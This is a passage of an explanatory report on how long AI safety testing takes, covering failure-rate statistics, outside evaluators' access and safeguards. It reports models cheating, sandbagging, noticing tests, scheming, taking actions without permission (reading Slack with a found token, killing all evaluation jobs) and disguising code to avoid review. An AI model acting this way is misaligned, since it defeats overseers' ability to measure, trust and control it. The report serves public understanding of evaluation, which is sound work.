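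$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. For a product with 10 million uses a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials can't show that.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 10 million uses |
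|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Cutting a test from 10,000 trials to 1,000 makes the smallest failure rate it can rule out about ten times larger. Most readers won't notice the difference, because the company can still report zero failures.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. A thousand rewordings of ten requests provide much less information than a thousand unrelated requests. People looking for a weakness will choose requests that ordinary users would never send. By contrast, a test built from hard cases will usually show more failures than everyday use would.

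### Forecasting rare failures

Running 30 million trials before each launch would be expensive, and for long agent tasks it would be infeasible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs far fewer. It estimates the probability that a request will produce a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. A request that produces a dangerous answer once in a million attempts would pass almost any ordinary test, but this method can estimate how rare that answer is. A developer can calculate the probability of an exact piece of text from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the model to write it.

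The forecast depends on the requests in the sample that are most likely to produce the failure. The highest probability of failure for any single request tends to rise as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises predictably. In a hypothetical example, the highest probability is one in a million among 100 requests, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, 10 million requests will include one that produces the failure about one time in ten. A developer would then expect to see the failure on the first day of a large launch, although it had probably never occurred in testing.

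Their forecasts held for several kinds of behavior, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This greatly reduces the number of test requests needed, but forecasts from 1,000 test requests would still cover only the first million uses, or about two and a half hours for the product with 10 million uses a day.

The method also depends on a sample that resembles the requests customers will send, and a new feature or a popular jailbreak can quickly change those requests. The developer has to decide in advance which behavior to look for. The method would not have warned OpenAI about ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, because the company was not measuring flattery. A forecast is therefore most useful for known dangers in ordinary use, and it can't replace red teaming.

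### GPT-4o's week of tests

The best-documented dispute over a compressed safety test concerns the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic harm to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers did the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees.

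OpenAI did not dispute that the tests were done in one week. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that the week had been enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". He added that this was not the best way to run the tests and that the team had told itself not to do it again. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

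The team had done a good deal of work before that week. It began dry runs a few weeks before the launch date and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. Outside red teamers had been working with earlier snapshots since March. In April, the preparedness team and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

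This fallback was probably the best part of the plan. Without it, a serious fault found on the fifth day of testing would have forced the company to either release the model with the fault or miss the launch date. OpenAI also held back some features for further safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that the voice function was postponed to the fall.

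This left little time to analyze the results, as the team warned the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews them and advises the leaders. The party invitations can't have changed any score, but testers who have already received one know which result management expects. Many employees expected the model to pass, and the Post's report mentions no danger that the tests missed. The main complaint was that nobody could be confident of this after such a hurried first attempt.

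Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Complaints continued despite the promise of more time. A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened testing ahead of the release of its o3 model.

### What system cards admit about time

Companies now sometimes disclose their own time pressure. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic said it used the model "extensively" to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyze results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such work to influence how people measure its abilities. It also warned that teams on such tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

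Anthropic judged that the risk from Opus 4.6 was not significant, for two reasons. It considered dangerous hidden goals unlikely in a model trained by its current methods, and its tests had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular if Opus 4.6 also worked on the test software. A developer could reduce this problem by having an older, well-studied model repair the software, or by having a person approve every change to it. Both would probably be slower.

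A more critical LessWrong review, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, argues that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, that releases now come every month or two, and that outside testers get only days. The reviewer still expected that proper testing would have supported the release, so the objection is to the quality of the evidence more than to the decision. Anthropic's own admission partly supports this objection.

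OpenAI's card for Astra discloses how little time outside testers had. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days, with fast access to the model's reasoning on two of them. The UK's AI Security Institute said limited time reduced the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete its agent-based tests of how easily people can monitor the model.

### Whether automation makes up for less time

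Developers can reasonably argue that a day of testing is more useful than it was in 2024. Models now write attacks, simulate users and software tools, and grade the results, so a team can run far more trials in a week.

OpenAI simulated Astra at work using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending, while another model simulated realistic responses from the software tools. A monitor then rated each ending for misbehavior on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to.

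Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for Sol (0.135%). In one flagged case, an employee asked why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages, apparently without permission.

A small test could easily have missed all of this. With 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no severe flag for Astra would have been

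$$(1 - 0.00063)^{1000} \approx 53\%$$

People could not have done the work in the same time. At ten minutes per task, reading one model's endings would take about 9,000 hours, or more than 22 working days for a team of 50. So a short automated test can be better than a long manual one for finding rare and clearly defined misbehavior.

However, more trials help only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and models increasingly recognize tests. In the simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Even without the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. That supports OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better, but excluding those tasks does not account for awareness that a model doesn't write down. In its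 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness that the model does not always put into words.

Astra expressed awareness more often in Apollo's scenarios, which Apollo designed to tempt the model into deception, with rates of 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Running the same scenarios ten times as often would narrow the margin of error but would not change that conclusion.

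Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a model could deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. With Sol, it caught nearly all of them. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra did this only under instruction, so the result doesn't show that it tends to sandbag on its own. Still, a low score from an automated test is now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than it was one generation earlier.

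Grading can also be unreliable when the judge is closely related to the model being tested. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong review, points out that Anthropic's evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The review claims that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe. Using a judge from another company would help and would add a modest amount of time.

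Automated tests also stop being informative once models become good enough at them. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity benchmarks, and Anthropic wrote that its current tests could no longer track progress in that field. In AI research, the model had roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer rule out the next danger level from scores alone, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. A survey takes little time, but the respondents worked for the company that wanted to launch the model.

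Automation can best make up for a shorter testing period when the danger is known, a program or a reliable judge can recognize it, and the model is unlikely to detect that it is being tested. It helps much less with finding new kinds of failure, detecting deception, and measuring what a novice can do with the model's help. A developer short on time should automate the counting of known failures and use the staff time this frees to read transcripts, improve elicitation and build tests from recent incidents.

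Even then, faster internal tests won't bring the launch forward if the outside tests take longer.

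## Tests by outside evaluators

Outside testing took longest in the invented schedule, at 20 days. In practice, evaluators often get less time. The developer decides when they start, which version they see and sometimes what they may publish.

### Arranging an outside test

The developer and the outside evaluator first need an agreement. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, which limited what it could reveal about OpenAI's confidential information. METR accepts no pay for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens.

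The developer then gives the evaluator secure access to the model. The weights usually stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends tasks through an API, a connection between programs. OpenAI gave METR access to the final and "railfree" versions of Sol, along with the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), a setup guide for its coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

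"Railfree" presumably means that OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards, much as Anthropic does in its "helpful only" versions. Such a version is suitable for testing dangerous abilities, but evaluators need one with all the safeguards on to test how well they work. Testing both the abilities and the safeguards thoroughly takes more time.

An outside test may cover only one or two questions. METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a restricted form of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policy.

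After the test, the developer reviews what the evaluator has written. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 test, and METR approved the final wording. For Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. Even so, METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

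Evaluation reports often come out at launch, so the writing and the developer's review have to fit into the days before it. Other reports come much later. METR dates its GPT-4o evaluation to August 7, 2024, twelve weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

### Why half the time gives less than half the work

Before an evaluator can start measuring, engineers have to connect its harness to the new model, check that the model uses the tools correctly and fix whatever breaks, and then elicitation can begin.

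If access lasts $D$ days and this preparation takes $s$ days, $D - s$ useful days remain. Halving the access leaves less than half of them:

$$\frac{D/2 - s}{D - s} < \frac{1}{2} \qquad \text{for } 0 < s < \frac{D}{2}$$

If preparation takes 4 days, an evaluator given 20 days has 16 left for testing, one given 10 days has 6, and one given 5 days has 1. A company that cuts the outside evaluation period from 20 days to 5 therefore eliminates 15 of the 16 testing days.

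Missing data can take up time too. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, says the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on less complete evidence.

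Test results can also be hard to interpret. METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

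| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. So the outside test depended partly on the developer's own measurements. More time might have helped, because METR could have changed the prompts and the exact wording of tasks, which it believes affect how often a model cheats, and tried again.

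A developer can do much of the preparation before the access period starts by signing the contract early, sending the setup guide in advance and letting the evaluator practice on an older model. If this saved all 4 days in the invented schedule, outside testing would take 16 days without losing useful work, and the total would fall from 42 days to 38.

### Access periods from GPT-4 to late 2026

The table shows what evaluators or developers have published about access for some of the better-known tests. The dates for GPT-5 come from miclchen's list. Dashes mark missing information.

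| Evaluator | Model and launch date | Access period | Version and depth | Stated limits or complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, then called ARC Evals | GPT-4, March 2023 | – | Early versions, without its own fine-tuning | A reliable judgment would need the final version and fine-tuning |
| US and UK government institutes | o1, December 2024 | Limited, no number of days | Version from before the launch | More time could have widened the findings |
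| METR | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Tests of a finished model give only limited assurance |
| METR | o3, April 2025 | "Relatively short" | Simple agent software | More elicitation would probably raise the scores |
| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | – | Early snapshot | – |
| METR | GPT-5, August 2025 | 22 days to preliminary results | Began with an early checkpoint | – |
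| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | – | – | Could not properly test the final configuration |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | – | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought | Checking for hidden misbehavior needs deep access to internal systems |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 10 business days | API access | Preliminary evaluation |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3 days | Fast access to reasoning on 2 of them | Low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence |
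| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | – | Limited time reduced the depth of analysis |

The US institute in the second row has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

There are too few figures to establish a trend in how many days evaluators get. The depth of access has improved more clearly, at least for METR, which could not fine-tune GPT-4 but could read Sol's raw reasoning. Deeper access takes time to use, because someone has to read that reasoning.

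Apollo had three days, the shortest period in the table. OpenAI had almost four weeks between its first warning about Astra and the launch, which seems long enough to have given outside testers more time with some version of the model.

### The Financial Times report on o3

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to test OpenAI's latest models. GPT-4's testers had six months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes the report, which cited eight people familiar with the matter.

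City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester in its headline, who thought OpenAI should be more cautious as models improved. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that at least one dangerous capability did not surface until two months into testing.

The newspaper also reported a gap in the tests. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models on subjects such as biology for some tests of dangerous abilities, to see how much the models could help an attacker. According to The Decoder, it had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

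OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that the company follows best practices and documents them openly.

Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the cut in testing time. OpenAI was still changing GPT-4 during those six months, so some of the testing covered versions it never released. But METR's remark about o3 supports the complaint, and OpenAI's reply doesn't address the capability found after two months. A week of automated tests for known dangers would probably have missed that capability, which testers took two months to notice in GPT-4. Without details of it, outsiders can't judge how serious it was or whether current tests would find it sooner.

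### What outside tests have changed

The clearest case is Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, either within Anthropic or to the public. Anthropic never released that snapshot. It trained the model further before publishing Apollo's advice in its May 2025 system card, and said that the final version had largely lost the problem.

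Apollo's advice was useful because Anthropic could still change the weights. If the same finding had come in launch week, Anthropic would have had to postpone the release or ignore the advice. But the final version still needed its own test.

Evaluators also review a developer's arguments. METR (2026) examined the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

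Such a review can come too late to affect a launch. METR's criticism appeared in May. Another METR review, of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, came out on March 12, after the model's February release, and covered the versions of the report dated February 11 and March 3 (METR, 2026). A late review can still improve the next report, and it gives readers an outside opinion on a claim they can't check.

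Some outside testing can be done independently of the launch schedule. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another exercise at OpenAI paired a METR employee with one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Because a monitoring system covers more than one model, evaluators can test it without waiting for a release candidate.

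### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

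OpenAI agreed days later and promised assessors "editorial independence". But according to The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies worried that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports and only redacted confidential information.

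The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 were better for METR than earlier reports had suggested. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

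Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR at the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio has this level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

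Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It says the scheme aims to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

### What METR found in eleven weeks

METR had already begun a longer review at Anthropic, which is the best available example of what deep access can produce. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the review ran from August 12 to October 29, and METR received data on training, computation and unreleased models and interviewed staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that this work was separate from the embedding scheme.

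METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

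These results are less reassuring than those in the Opus 5.5 system card of September 22, where Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI and described external testing as consistent with this. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have sped up development by a factor of about $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$, slightly less than a doubling, and the estimate is very uncertain. METR's longer review also included newer, unreleased models.

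With 10 business days of API access, METR could measure how well one model did five tasks. To estimate how fast the whole company was progressing, it needed internal results from many models over several years, which doubling or tripling the days of API access would not have provided.

### Speed, depth and independence

Standing access reduces the tradeoff between speed and depth. Evaluators who already have accounts, know the software and have seen earlier checkpoints can spend nearly all their time on the new model. They can also investigate questions that a launch test can't answer. After testing Sol, METR wrote that a traditional test before launch cannot establish whether models are learning to evade the company's monitoring.

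But someone still has to test the final version, and staff are limited. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He sells security services, but arithmetic supports his claim. If a company releases a model every month or two, six people who also have to study training, incidents and monitoring will have only a few person-weeks for each launch test.

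The developer's control over access is the main threat to evaluators' independence. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But The Indian Express reports that they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Evaluators embedded at a lab have even more access to lose. One measure under discussion would also bar them from working at another lab at the same time, tying them more closely to one company.

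METR is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so financial pressure seems to be a smaller problem for it. Commercial evaluators may have more to lose by offending a client. One example is Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which is also working with Anthropic.

Redactions make an outside evaluation less convincing to readers who can't see the missing evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic argued that this information could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself considered ambiguous.

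Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside groups but thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an auditor could verify. On her view, giving evaluators more time or letting them work inside the company can't turn their judgment into a proper audit.

So far, deep access seems to have done more good than harm. METR published its doubts about the early warning threshold two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut, which suggests that working inside the company had not silenced it. But METR is only one evaluator, and it has secure funding and unusually good terms.

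### Rules on testing time

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for enough time to design, debug, run and analyze tests. The code sets no fixed minimum, but it gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most types of serious risk and most test methods.

METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5, half of that figure, and Apollo had three days with Astra. METR came closer with GPT-5, working for 17 business days up to its preliminary results. These comparisons don't prove a breach, because the figure is an example and also applies to the developer's own test teams.

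American rules are vaguer. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Government agencies or organizations they license would carry out mandatory tests, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If the law also guaranteed access, evaluators would depend less on a developer's goodwill.

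A legal minimum of 20 business days for outside testing would lengthen some launches. If the days in the invented schedule are calendar days, the minimum would raise outside testing from 20 days to 28 and the total from 42 to 50. The total would be 45 days if evaluators started testing the uncompressed checkpoint the day compression began.

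## Safeguards, internal use and staged release

One bad answer is enough to show that a model is dangerous. Showing that a fix works is harder, because the developer has to check that people can't get a similar answer another way and that ordinary users can still do their work. A danger found in an afternoon can take weeks to fix. Until the fix is ready, the developer can keep the model inside the company or release it to a few chosen users, but both options have risks.

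### The repair loop

If a test shows that a candidate can break into well-protected computer systems, the developer could train the model to refuse requests to do so, but that produces a new checkpoint, which needs another round of tests. The developer could also build a classifier to detect these requests and retrain it without changing the model's weights.

To build a classifier, staff collect dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and train it to tell them apart. Red teamers then try to get past it, and the attacks that succeed become new training examples. The team also has to run the classifier on ordinary requests and count the false alarms. A stricter classifier stops more attacks but usually blocks more ordinary requests, so the team has to repeat both tests after every change.

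If each round takes $T$ days and succeeds with the same probability $p$, the average time to finish is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{time}] = \frac{T}{p}$$

The invented schedule allowed 10 days for one round of repair and retest. If each round has a 50% chance of success, a working repair takes 20 days on average, and there is a one-in-eight chance that it takes more than 30 days. In practice, the chance of success may fall with each round, because the team fixes the easiest faults first.

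### Why false alarms take so much work

Dangerous requests are rare, so even a good classifier mostly stops harmless ones. If a share $h$ of requests is dangerous, and the classifier catches a share $r$ of those but also blocks a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of blocked requests that were really dangerous is

$$\frac{rh}{rh + f(1-h)}$$

A service might receive 10 million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones would stop 950 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones a day, so only 1.9% of the blocked requests would be dangerous.

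Measuring a false alarm rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 points takes about 19,000 harmless requests. A computer can run these quickly, but someone has to check that they are harmless and that enough of them come from people who work on subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as biologists and security engineers. An average over all customers would hide how often the classifier blocks these groups. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October 2026 that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this strictness to win customers.

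Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive in Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. When a classifier detects a risky subject, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A wrongly flagged user gets a weaker answer rather than none, so Anthropic can use a more sensitive classifier. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to distill the model, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, as expected if the classifiers catch nearly all of them.

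Anthropic's staff, the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers all attacked these cyber safeguards, as did participants in a bug bounty, which pays people who report weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. A developer that waited for unbreakable safeguards would never release anything, so it has to decide how much effort an attack should require for a safeguard to be good enough.

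### Quick patches and slow repairs

Developers can patch some faults quickly at launch and fix them properly in a later model. The system card for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own website, and said it was working on the fault in the training of future models.

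Writing a new system prompt takes far less time than another round of post-training and doesn't change the weights. But it protects only people who use the model with that prompt. Other companies that build products on the model write their own prompts, so their users may not get the same protection.

Larger repairs compete with the company's other work for staff. After Claude models took unauthorized actions in tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused new product features and put pre-training researchers on safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Such criteria make it harder to predict how long a repair will take, but they stop a manager from declaring it finished just because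 the scheduled time has run out.

### Use inside the company

Employees usually get a new model well before customers do. They find faults in it and use it to work faster. But an agent inside an AI company can have access to source code, servers and even the tests used to evaluate it, access that few customers would give it.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example. The post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was so reliable that staff often gave it more freedom, and checked on it less often, than earlier models. In the rare cases when it failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions occasionally seemed to hide this. In one episode described in *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki, someone asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it shut down all the evaluation jobs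 on the system despite explicit warnings to be careful.

In one example from the later card for Mythos 5, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's work to avoid a second review. This is more worrying than an ordinary coding mistake, because the review existed to catch mistakes.

### What a 24-hour review can find

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so Anthropic held its 24-hour alignment review to check whether the model would damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and wide internal use began.

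Two secondhand summaries give details of the review, but they are less reliable than the card itself. *Section 4a* says that people from several teams, including alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), carried out the review before the model became available in agent tools. According to the wiki, they ran about 12 light checks in parallel, including attempts to get the model to smuggle out its own weights, checks for sandbagging, and a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff.

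A day is enough for checks like these because they are mostly automated and can run in parallel. It isn't enough to find rare behavior that appears only after a model has worked on a difficult task for hours. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic's account covers both testing and early internal use, so at least some of the incidents probably happened after the review. The review was still worth a day because it could have stopped an obviously dangerous model, and it probably didn't delay the public release.

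After such a review, the company depends heavily on monitoring. Anthropic had already been relying on monitoring for weeks when it published a separate risk assessment of Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after wide internal use began. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that red teamers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. In the system card, it also admitted that oversights, found late in the evaluation, had put it at risk of trusting the monitoring of the model's reasoning too much.

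The public knew very little during those six weeks. Most outsiders had seen only a leaked draft until Anthropic published its card and risk assessment on the day it announced partner access. Google took longer to disclose harm from a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. Google disclosed the incident in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

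Amodei now wants the law to require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they deploy a frontier model internally, Mathur reports. Regulators could block the deployment if they found the risk unacceptable. Companies can currently deploy a model internally overnight, but under this proposal they might have to wait for a government decision.

### The 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a longer delay for one kind of internal use. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

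Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the wait doesn't apply to security and alignment work, for which staff can use the model as soon as the company has approved it for internal use. This boundary may be hard to enforce, because better training environments or debugging tools can serve both safety and capability research. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

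The 14-day wait should delay the new model's own launch very little, because outside tests, red teaming and work on classifiers can continue in the meantime. It would delay the next model if Anthropic planned to use the new one to build it.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he proposed 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help develop the next one, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's own trial. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals waited none would fall behind, which is a reasonable argument for a common rule. But even 14 days would be useful if the company spent them on tests, given that Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

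### How staged release works

In a staged release, the developer expands access in steps and watches for problems before each one. The stages below are common, though a company may combine or skip them.

| Stage | What it limits | What the developer can learn | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen partners | Who has access | Faults in demanding professional work | Attacks by strangers, since the developer has vetted everyone |
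| Limited features | What most users can do | How ordinary work goes and whether the limits hold | Faults in the withheld functions |
| Paid tiers | How many people have access | Common faults and the first real attacks | Problems among people who use only the free version |
| Everyone | Only forbidden uses | Rare faults and persistent attacks | Harms that build up over months |

The benefit of a staged release is clearest when a fault is visible. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, the full service has 10 million conversations a day, and the team needs 30 cases to recognize the pattern and another day to restore the old model. With a full release, the team sees 30 cases within 43 minutes, but another 1,000 occur during the rollback. With 1% of the traffic, it takes three days to see 30 cases, and only 10 more occur during the rollback. The smaller release avoids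 about 990 bad conversations in exchange for a delay of roughly three days.

Rollback works only if the old model is still available and acceptable, which wasn't entirely true when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. It also depends on monitoring that can detect the fault. Users complain about nonsense or flattery, but someone who gets help with a weapon will not report it.

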